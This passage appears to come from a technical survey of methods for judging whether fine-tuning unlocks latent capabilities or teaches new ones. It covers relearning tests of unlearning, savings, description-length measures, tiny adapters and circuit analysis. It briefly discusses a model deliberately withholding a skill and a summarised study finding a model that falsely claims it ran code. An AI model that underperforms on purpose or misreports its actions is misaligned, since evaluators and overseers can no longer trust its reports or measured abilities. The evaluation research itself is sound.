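Compared with the control networks in the first row, which never saw the class, only Bad Teacher clearly left traces of the class on both datasets. Without that comparison, all three unlearning methods would seem to have done so. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the control's result and treat only the excess as evidence of earlier training on the class. The control can recover because features it learned for other classes also help to identify the missing one.

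Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so the number of steps a model needs to relearn information can't show whether that information was hidden or removed. Their test uses fine-tuning data that can't supply the answers. They divide the facts a model should have forgotten into two groups that give no clues about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They fine-tune the model on 628 questions from the first group and test it on 157 from the second. If the model's accuracy on the second group recovers, the information must already have been in its weights.

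For facts that the models had learned in pretraining, accuracy on the second group returned to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. This was true of every unlearning method they tried that had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. As a control, they took a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

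In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored almost all of the original performance even though their fine-tuning data was unrelated to the removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that a model retrained without the removed data should show no such recovery.

This kind of test is better than counting steps, but Deeb and Roger concede that it suits facts more than skills. Training a model on one organization's founding date doesn't help it predict another's. But training on some programming problems improves performance on others, so an evaluator can't easily find training problems that reveal the skill without also teaching it.

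Several other results show that slow relearning is hard to interpret:

- In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models recovered little because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, so they seemed to have forgotten the subject thoroughly when they were simply broken.
- In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), fine-tuning at a tenth of the usual learning rate hardly restored any accuracy. An evaluator who tried only that rate would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger tried six rates and kept the best result.
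- Image generators in *UNO* (2025) relearned a removed type of handwritten digit *less* readily than a model that had never seen it, which would make their savings negative. With photographs of faces, the result was the reverse.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that gains in accuracy are hard to compare when models start from different scores, and compares models at matched starting points instead.

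### Savings from parts that the tasks share

The main objection to using savings as a test is that a model may need less training because the new task shares parts with tasks it has already learned, even if it didn't already have the capability. If a fluent reader of Spanish needs 250 hours to learn to read Italian and someone who reads only Japanese needs 1,000, the savings are 75%. But the Spanish reader didn't already know Italian, only a related vocabulary and grammar, and still had to learn the rest.

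*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, September 2026) proves that this can happen in a neural network. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the right answer is the sum of the outputs of m + 1 ReLU neurons. Each neuron responds to one direction in the input, called a feature. The network has learned m of these features exactly in pretraining. The remaining feature is at right angles to all the others, so they don't reveal where it points. The network has one spare neuron for learning it, whose weights start out tiny and point in a random direction.

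Fine-tuning then works as follows:

1. The output weights, which determine how much each neuron counts, adjust much faster than the directions of the neurons. These are the two timescales.
2. A neuron turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. The tiny neuron therefore turns very fast, while the old ones barely move.
3. The tiny neuron turns toward the missing feature, and the output weights settle at their correct values.

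By the theorem, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for this, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of m × d examples, roughly because each feature consists of d unknown numbers. With d = 500 and m = 20, fine-tuning involves 500 unknown numbers, and training from scratch involves 10,500 for the 20 old features and the new one. If the examples needed are in the same proportion, fine-tuning takes about 95% fewer. With 100 old features instead of 20, it would take about 99% fewer.

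Yet the pretrained network had no information about the new feature. Finding it took about as many examples as learning a single neuron from scratch, so the savings on the new part were roughly zero. The 95% savings came entirely from the 20 features the network didn't have to relearn. Because we know exactly what this network had learned, we know that an evaluator who took high savings as proof of a latent capability would be wrong here.

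The theorem covers an idealized case in which the output weights adapt infinitely fast, the spare neuron starts out vanishingly small, and d is at least some multiple of m². But Boursier and Flammarion's experiments with less ideal networks gave similar results. With 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, a network that started from random weights fitted its training data almost perfectly but did much worse on new data. Fine-tuning with two timescales found the new feature, while fine-tuning all the weights at one rate damaged the old features and did worse on new data. The savings that an evaluator measures therefore also depend on how well the fine-tuning method suits the model. A network that had actually been pretrained, instead of starting with the ideal weights, could also learn the new feature, but it needed more data and more passes through it.

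If we treat capability as a matter of degree, savings can be defended as a measure of it, because a model with 20 of a capability's 21 parts has most of that capability. But savings don't settle whether the model already had the capability, because the missing part may be essential. For example, a chemist who knows every step of a synthesis except one still can't make the compound.

### Choosing the baseline

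The savings depend heavily on what "from scratch" includes. It can mean training a random network on the task data alone, but for many tasks this never works, as with the random network that Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on grade-school math problems. The cost from scratch is then infinite, and a pretrained model has savings of 100% whether it needs ten examples or ten thousand. If only forty examples of the invented operation ◇ exist, a pretrained model that learns it also has savings of 100%, even though it had never been given the rule.

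An evaluator can avoid this by supplying unlimited task data. Hernandez and colleagues could nearly do so for Python, with 22 billion characters of code. But nobody has billions of math problems with good solutions, or billions of examples of successful cyberattacks. A network trained from scratch on that much data would also have to learn English and general reasoning, so its training cost would cover much more than the skill in question.

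The other obvious baseline for training from scratch is the whole pretraining run plus fine-tuning, since that is how models really come to do these tasks. Almost every later skill then looks latent. LIMA's fine-tuning took 1/124,000 of the compute of its pretraining, so its savings are 99.9992%. For models that had never read about a dangerous part of biology, fine-tuning on as much as 0.06% of the pretraining tokens would still give savings of 99.94%. With this baseline, savings are one minus fine-tuning's share of the total compute, so they have the same problems as a cutoff based on that share.

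A better baseline is a model that has everything except the capability, such as one pretrained on filtered data. Suppose that a random network needs a million examples to pass a chemistry test, and a model that has read everything except chemistry needs 20,000. The savings for three tested models are then:

| Examples the tested model needs | Savings against the random network | Savings against the model without chemistry |
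|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.98% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 15,000 | 98.5% | 25% |

All three models seem to have already had the chemistry capability when the random network is the baseline, but only the first two do when the baseline is the model without chemistry. The random network still doesn't count as having the capability under the second baseline, because its savings are now −4,900%.

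Evaluators then have to decide what "everything except the capability" means. If the filter removes only papers on one family of compounds, the baseline model is still trained on most of chemistry and learns the rest quickly, so the tested model's savings will be modest. If the filter also removes physics, mathematics and all other technical writing, the baseline model learns slowly and the savings rise. Removing all text would leave a random network. The choice of filter determines which prior knowledge counts as part of the capability, and the evaluator should state that choice before measuring anything.

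Pretraining a large model on filtered data is also too expensive for most evaluators. A cheaper baseline, closer to Ebbinghaus's, is the number of examples needed to teach the *same* model an invented subject. If a model needs 400 examples for the invented subject and 3 for chemistry, the savings are about 99%, and the model's general speed at learning can't explain them. But chemistry may be easier to learn than an invented subject even for a model with no prior capability in it, just as *Don Juan* was easier for Ebbinghaus than nonsense.

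## Counting the information that the fine-tuner supplies

An evaluator can measure how many bits of information fine-tuning added to the model, rather than the resources used in training, and credit the original model only with the rest. Suppose someone adds 500 bytes to a network, about the size of a short paragraph, and it then solves most grade-school math problems. Nobody could fit a working knowledge of English and arithmetic into a paragraph, so most of the skill must have been in the network already.

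This idea comes from the debate about probes. Voita and Titov (2020) counted the bits needed to send the right labels to someone who already has the network's internal states, instead of using control tasks as Hewitt and Liang had. With their method, description-length probing, a probe that needs thousands of labels to learn the task uses many bits, even if its final accuracy is excellent. Donoway and colleagues describe this work as a precursor of their measure, excess description length (EDL).

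### Sending the answers one at a time

A model that predicts well can also compress data. If it gives an answer probability p, a suitable code can record that answer in −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.71 takes about half a bit.

Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to give Bob her fine-tuned model without sending him billions of weights. Alice and Bob both have the original model, the training procedure and the questions in the fine-tuning data, but only Alice has the answers.

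1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob.
2. Both train their copies of the model on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice encodes the next answer using the updated model, and they continue until Bob has every answer.

Bob can then make any further passes through the data on his own. The bits Alice sent are therefore all he needed to turn the original model into the fine-tuned one. But this total overstates what the model learned, because some of the bits describe details that even the fine-tuned model can't predict. EDL leaves those out by subtracting what the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

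EDL = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) − n × L

Here cᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss per answer on new questions.

Suppose two fine-tuning runs both end with L at 0.5 bits. Run A has 100 examples, of which the first five take 3 bits each and the rest take 0.5. Run B has 10,000 examples, and the number of bits per example falls steadily from 3 to 0.5, averaging 1.75.

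| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits Alice sends | 62.5 | 17,500 |
| Bits the final model needs for as many new answers | 50 | 5,000 |
| EDL | 12.5 | 12,500 |

Run B used 100 times as many examples as run A but supplied 1,000 times as much information. The 12.5 bits in run A are enough to pick one option out of about 5,800, and those options could all be things the model can already do. The 12,500 bits in run B, about 1.6 kilobytes, could specify much more than that choice.

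EDL has an advantage over a count of examples. If the trainer in run A had used 10,000 examples and each one after the fifth had still taken 0.5 bits to encode, the count would have risen a hundredfold while EDL stayed at 12.5. EDL also reflects repeated passes through the data. If extra passes in run B lowered L from 0.5 to 0.3, EDL would rise by 2,000 bits, because the model would have learned more from the same answers.

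### Random labels and familiar rules

Suppose the answers in the fine-tuning data are random letters from A to D, so each takes 2 bits to encode. The model can memorize them all, but the answers to new questions are random too and still take 2 bits each, so EDL is zero. As a control, Donoway and colleagues shuffled the labels in real datasets, and EDL fell to nearly zero. EDL can be negative if memorizing makes the model overconfident. For example, if 1,000 training answers took 2 bits each and new answers took 2.3 bits each after training, EDL would be −300 bits.

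A low EDL therefore isn't enough to show that a capability was latent. A random network that memorizes forty examples of the invented operation a ◇ b = 3a − b also has an EDL near zero, because it has learned nothing that helps with new questions. EDL can help show whether a capability was latent only if the fine-tuned model also passes a test on new questions.

One example can have a large effect when the model can already respond in several ways. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose a model has eight such ways of answering, gives each a probability of 1/8, and is trained on one example that fits only one of them. Encoding that example's answer takes 3 bits. The model then responds in that way, and every later answer takes 3 fewer bits to encode than it would have before training. An EDL of 3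 bits is therefore enough to produce the right answers to any number of questions that the model could already solve.

The operation ◇ is a harder case. If a pretrained model assigns equal probability to 1,000 simple formulas, identifying 3a − b among them takes about 10 bits. That count describes the fine-tuning better than "forty examples" does, but any cutoff above 10 bits still implies that the model could compute ◇ before anyone had invented it.

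### How the bits grow with the data

Donoway and colleagues therefore look at both the size of EDL and how it changes as the fine-tuning dataset grows. When fine-tuning elicits a capability, the first few examples supply nearly all the information, and EDL per example falls from the start. When fine-tuning teaches the model a new capability, EDL per example can rise before it falls.

They explain the rise with a simplified task made up of K separate concepts. The model learns a concept the first time it meets an example of it, which lowers the cost of later answers about that concept by Δ bits. With n examples drawn at random,

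EDL ≈ K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

After a few examples, the final model still hasn't learned most of the concepts, so it would need almost as many bits to encode new answers as it needed for the ones it trained on. The difference grows as the model learns more of the task. The table compares a task of 100 concepts, where Δ is 2 bits, with a run like run A at different sizes.

| Examples | EDL per example, selecting a known skill | EDL per example, learning 100 concepts |
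|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 100 | 0.125 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 179 | 0.07 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0125 bits | 0.20 bits |

The peak comes at about 1.79 examples per concept. Both columns fall after that, so an evaluator who starts measuring at 1,000 examples could miss the difference in shape. The total can also mislead when there are few examples. After ten examples, the model that is learning the concepts has hardly learned anything, so it has absorbed only about 0.9 bits, less than the 12.5 bits of the model that already had the skill.

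Learning the answer format can hide the pattern too. A model learns a phrase like "The answer is" quickly, so EDL per example may fall at first even when the rest of the task is entirely new. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

The main experiments are in a companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It reports that when a capability is latent, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of the model's best performance, and that teaching a new one takes orders of magnitude more information for comparable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and complex reasoning.

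In the most convincing experiment, the researchers knew that the model had the relevant skill because they had taught it beforehand. According to the preview by Donoway and colleagues, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in operator notation turned a later teaching task into elicitation, and the information needed for that task, as measured by EDL, fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

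The experiment doesn't show that EDL can distinguish a model that has a skill from one that has only most of its parts. Donoway and colleagues write that training on *related* tasks can also shift the pattern from teaching to elicitation. A model that lacks one essential part of a skill might therefore show the elicitation pattern while it learns that part.

### When a latent skill takes many bits

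A model that confidently withholds a skill can have a high EDL. Suppose it can judge whether parentheses balance but has learned to give the wrong answer with 99% confidence. Encoding each right answer takes 6.6 bits at first. If this falls evenly to zero over 5,000 examples, the model's EDL is about 16,600 bits. A random network starts by guessing, so each answer takes 1 bit at first, and if this falls evenly to zero over 2,000 examples, its EDL is 1,000 bits. With a cutoff between these two EDLs, the random network would count as already having the skill, and the model that actually had it would not.

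Most skills that worry evaluators are much harder than balancing parentheses. For a randomly initialized network that must first learn English, the loss starts at about 15.6 bits per token. If the loss averages 3 bits per token above its final value over a billion tokens, EDL is 3 billion bits, or 375 megabytes, compared with 16,600 bits for the withholding model.

An evaluator could also reduce the problem by training the model to answer honestly on unrelated subjects before measuring EDL. The measurement would then reflect less of the bad habit, provided that the unrelated training doesn't teach the skill.

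EDL also depends on the training procedure. If run A had used a lower learning rate, the high-loss early phase might have lasted for 50 examples instead of five. EDL would then be 125 bits instead of 12.5, although the original model is the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as real information about how efficiently a procedure learns, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models. But the dependence is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know about the weights. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they say that reinforcement learning needs further work.

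EDL also depends on the test questions. If a new skill saves 5 bits on each answer it applies to, but applies to only 1% of answers, the average saving is just 0.05 bits per answer. An evaluator interested in a rare and dangerous skill should therefore test that skill separately.

Finally, EDL measures how well a model predicts answers, which doesn't always match how well it performs. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. The 32-billion-weight model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting solutions they hadn't trained on. So their EDL could be positive with little or no gain in reasoning.

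### The shortest program that passes

Task complexity avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on any one training procedure. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, the complexity of a task at a given score is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. They write it C(T) for a program that has to do everything itself, and C(T | θ) for one that may use the weights θ of a model. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

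I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

For example, if the shortest program takes 8 billion bits without the model and 8,000 bits with it, the model supplies 99.9999% of the information needed.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because no general method can prove that a program is the shortest. But the length of any working program is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs for three open models. Some contained a compressed prompt, others compressed training data and the code to fine-tune on it, and others adapter weights. They measured each program's length but left out standard Python libraries, which they treated as part of the machine.

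On GSM8K, the test of grade-school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as large. A program of similar size to the first, 3,992 bits, also raised Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

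These results support Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which concerns complex tasks that become simple once a program can use the model. The results don't settle what counts as simple. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one program length in bits and one score as the cutoff, so they report the whole curve of scores against program lengths.

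### The far end of the curve

The trivialization objection applies to the right-hand end of that curve, where the program has no length limit. Olmo3-7B has about 7 billion weights, which take up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, at 16 bits each. A program of that length can contain a finished model and overwrite any network of the same size with it, so the starting network makes no difference.

One of the measured curves comes close to this point. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of SmolLM3, so a program that long could replace every weight.

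The curves separate at shorter program lengths. A program of about 5 million bits was enough to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score of 67.6%, while the randomly initialized copy scored no higher than 1.1% at any length tested. A 112-billion-bit program would do better, because it could contain the finished model. The tested programs came from training the random copy on math problems, so 1.1% is the best score those methods reached, not the best a random network could reach.

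A limit on bits also excludes the theorems and experiments in which small changes made random networks useful. At 16 bits each, the 203,776 weights that Zhong and Andreas trained for modular addition can hold 3.3 million bits. A complete table of the 39,601 possible sums takes about 300,000 bits. The trained weights could store the whole task ten times over, so the network's success is no evidence that the random weights already had the skill.

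Random weights contain no information about a task, so I(T; θ) should be about zero for a random network on every task. But researchers can't measure this directly, because they don't know C(T). For grade-school math, C(T) is presumably very large, since a program without a model has to handle ordinary English. However, someone might compress a small specialized model into a billion bits, which would lower the known upper bound to that size.

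For some tasks C(T) is clearly small. A few lines of code can balance parentheses with a counter, and "3*a-b" computes ◇ in five characters. A program can do such tasks without using the network, so under a limit of 4,358 bits, even a random network would count as having both capabilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore restrict their hypothesis to tasks with high C(T).

A short program can also run for a very long time. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, with no information about chess except the rules. The rules and the training code fit into a short program, so C(T) for expert chess is small. Because I(T; θ) can't be larger than C(T), even a champion chess network holds very little information about chess on this definition. The definition doesn't count the enormous amount of computation used to train the network. For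 skills that a program can learn by checking its own attempts, a limit on bits therefore has to be combined with a limit on running time.

### Updates of a few hundred bits

Training only a few numbers strictly limits the information that fine-tuning can add. A 16-bit number can take at most 2^16 values, so a run that adjusts 100 of them can produce at most 2^1,600 different models, whatever data and compute the trainer uses.

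*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* used this idea in 2025. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, but closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands. If each parameter has 16 bits, closing up to half of the gap took at most 1,600 bits, and closing 95% took 16,000 bits or more. Across different tasks, model sizes and model families, the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of parameters increased, with no sharp break at which to put a cutoff.

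*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with an adapter called TinyLoRA. It takes the most important directions of the matrix it modifies, combines them using fixed random matrices, and learns only how much of each random matrix to use. Many layers can share the same few learned numbers.

Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same parameters raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

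Morris and colleagues think supervised training needs more storage capacity because the model must learn to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the grader supplies at most one bit per attempt, marking it right or wrong. In their run, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes. The grader therefore supplied at most 90,000 bits, of which the adapter could store only 208.

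Those 208 bits could hold only about 20 three-digit answers, so the adapter can't have memorized the training problems, and it can't store a knowledge of arithmetic and English either. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions.

The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update. The same paper also reports results from training on a harder collection of problems. There, the same model is listed at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, a figure taken from earlier work, and at 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The gain from that baseline is 3.6 points rather than 15. Prompts and answer formats can easily change a starting score by this much, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from overcoming a problem with the prompt or format. The model still improved clearly on the harder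 tests in that set, going from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500.

The model had also been through instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show what it had learned from pretraining alone. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to do equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five.

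A small number of trained weights isn't always a small amount of information. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looked for behaviors that a model shows only in unusual situations, by fine-tuning models on blatant examples of a behavior while updating only part of an adapter. One test used an open Qwen model with 35 billion weights that was known to sometimes claim it had run code when it hadn't. Training 5% of the adapter brought out 64% as much of this behavior as training all of it. Training 5% brought out none of two other behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model.

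With too few trainable weights, the models learned nothing, and with all weights trainable, the differences disappeared. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%, and it varied with the behavior. The method relies on models picking up a behavior more easily when they already have it, so it needs control models or control behaviors for comparison. It doesn't make teaching a new behavior impossible, since even 5% of an adapter for a large model typically has room for millions of bits. Kane and colleagues studied tendencies in models already capable of the behavior, so their results don't show that the method can tell a latent capability from an absent one.

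### Short updates that are hard to find

A short update can take a lot of computation to find. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each. On GSM8K, finding the 26-byte update they report took 21 runs at that size, or about 1.9 million graded attempts.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made the difference between the size of an update and the cost of finding it part of their method. They wanted to guarantee how well a fine-tuned model would do on new problems. By their theorem, the gap between its average score on the training problems and on new ones is, with high probability, at most about

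√(C × ln 2 ÷ 2m)

where C is the length of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. (The full formula has some small extra terms.) For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits and m was 456,285, which gives a gap of about 8 percentage points. An update of a billion bits would give a gap far above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Zhu and colleagues first trained a much larger adapter as a teacher, then trained a tiny one to imitate it, because training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning worked less well. They rounded each of the tiny adapter's numbers to one of five values. Across four subjects, the resulting adapters took up 3,426 to 7,987 bits and kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The theorem counts only the final adapter, not the teacher, which was on average 14,796 times harder to compress.

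Zhu and colleagues say that their fine-tuning gave the base model new capabilities. Morris and colleagues describe similarly small updates as a change of style. The theorem is compatible with both descriptions, because it guarantees only that an improvement carries over to new problems. The length of the updates favors the second. It's hard to see how less than a kilobyte could contain a new ability to solve mathematics problems, although it could easily contain instructions for using one the model already had.

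That inference holds however many adapters a trainer tries, because the one they keep still contains no more than its few thousand bits. But the amount of searching required greatly affects what outsiders can do. A 16-byte key can open an encrypted file that holds a complete textbook, but someone without the key would have to try up to 2^128 possibilities. A model could similarly contain a dangerous skill that a few bytes would unlock, even though finding those bytes would take more compute than anyone has. An evaluator who reports the length of an update should therefore also report the compute used in the search, including failed runs and any teacher model.

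Program length is also one-sided evidence. A short program that works is good evidence that the model supplied most of a complex skill, but if researchers find only long programs, a shorter one may still exist. Better methods can therefore change the conclusion from teaching to elicitation, as TinyLoRA did by reducing millions of adapter weights to 13 numbers. They can't change it from elicitation to teaching, because the short program would still work.

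## Checking whether fine-tuning reuses circuits the model already had

A 26-byte update can't hold knowledge of arithmetic, but researchers can't tell from its size what it changed inside the network. They can sometimes find out by studying the network's circuits, the parts that carry out identifiable steps of a computation. By this test, fine-tuning counts as elicitation if it strengthens existing circuits or redirects them to a new use, and as teaching if it builds new ones, regardless of how many examples, FLOP or bits it took.

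### Comparing circuits in two models

Most known circuits in language models consist largely of attention heads, units that move information from one token's position to another. (GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each.) An evaluator can compare circuits in three steps:

1. Find the circuit in the fine-tuned model. The evaluator runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version with a different answer, then copies one head's activations from the second run into the first. If the right answer becomes much less likely, the head matters. Tracing which heads feed into it reveals the rest of the circuit.
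2. Look for the same circuit in the original model. The evaluator disables all the heads outside it and checks how much of the original's performance remains.
3. Swap activations between the models. Both models get the same prompt, and the evaluator copies the output of one part of the circuit from the fine-tuned model into the original. If the original's score rises to the fine-tuned model's, that part carries the gain.

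### A wrapper around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers whose skills they had chosen. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in strings, nearly always a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

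The model seems to have done this, since it did well on strings that followed the pattern and poorly on others. It also seemed to have lost the ability to count a's, but if the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and lowered performance on the new task. Probes could still read the number of a's from the model's internal states. The old computation still runs, and a small added part, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper", changes what the model does with the result.

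They also revived the old skill by training the model to count a's again. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of b's, and about 3,000 if b's had been rare. A control model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps, even at the higher of two learning rates. When b's had been rare, then, reviving the skill was not much faster than learning it for the first time, so the number of steps alone would have been poor evidence that the skill had survived.

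The same thing happened with models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained models on stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a control model that had no earlier training on twists. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

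Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. But they used learning rates 10 and 100 times lower than in pretraining, and at the higher of these rates fine-tuning sometimes did change how the model counted. Their experiment also shows that reusing an old circuit isn't enough for elicitation. A model that counts a's and adds one reuses a circuit, but it can't count b's. To discover this, an evaluator would have to test it on strings without the pattern.

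### Keeping track of boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the circuits that full-sized language models use for entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects is right 14% of the time.

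They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in the base model Llama-7B. Some heads find the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position on, and a final group fetches the object there. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
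| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The circuit's heads had the same roles in all four models. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic data that contained no boxes, so they can't simply have learned the task from those examples.

When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama, Llama scored as well as the fine-tuned model. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised its score considerably. The original and fine-tuned models must therefore represent this information in much the same way. But the output of the fetching heads already contains the answer, so copying it also carries over any improvement made earlier in the network. The gain may therefore have arisen before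 these heads.

The 72 heads account for less than half of Goat's improvement. Goat's own circuit has 175 heads, including most of Llama's. Prakash and colleagues found that the additional heads do the same jobs as the old ones, and they describe the result as an enhanced version of the same mechanism. These roughly 100 heads add to a skill that Llama clearly had, since it already scored 66%, though a critic could still call them a new mechanism. The dispute is about cases where the original model fails.

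### Tasks that the original model fails

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks for this reason. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights from 18.3% to 79.2%. The circuits before and after fine-tuning had mostly the same components, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits.

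The connections between components are better evidence of whether the model reused an old circuit than the components alone, because heads and layers form a circuit largely through how they work together. An evaluator who compared only the components would conclude that the model had reused one, even though a random network of the same architecture has all the same heads and layers.

Researchers can also compare the mechanisms in a fine-tuned model with those in a model trained from scratch. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) makes this comparison for GPT-2 on a decision task from neuroscience. A prompt might give motion as 0.3 left and 0.7 right, and color as 0.6 green and 0.4 red. If the prompt begins by naming motion, the model should choose right, because the motion is mostly to the right. If it begins by naming color, the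 model should choose left, because the color is mostly green and green means left.

GPT-2 trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples as the pretrained version to do equally well. Lin then disabled the attention heads one at a time. The fine-tuned network depended most on certain heads in later layers, while the network trained from scratch depended on first-layer heads that attended to the numbers. The fine-tuned network's important heads had no obvious connection to the task, and Lin suggests they developed in pretraining for general language use.

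This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network relied on parts it had before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it already had the skill. A network needs general language heads to write "Choose left" at all, so disabling them would hurt its score even if fine-tuning had taught it everything about making the decision. Lin studied only one task and describes many of the findings as qualitative.

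### What reasoning models add to base models

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and they often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek's R1. They ran the *base* model on the reasoning model's solutions and recorded how its activations differed shortly before a backtrack. Adding that difference to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more. Neither that difference nor a similar vector taken from the reasoning model had this effect when added to the base model's activations.

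So the base model already had an internal signal related to backtracking, but the signal didn't make it backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have connected the signal to a new behavior. Ward and colleagues point out that the signal is only part of the mechanism, since the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it. They also point out that they studied only one reasoning model.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they used the reasoning model's activations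 to pick a category and added that category's vector.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on mathematics tests, even though it steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate R1's solutions, it recovered only 11%. Two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B show the difference on MATH500:

| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model |
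|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

In tests on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, random vectors of the same length made the base models perform worse, so the directions of the trained vectors mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches it new steps.

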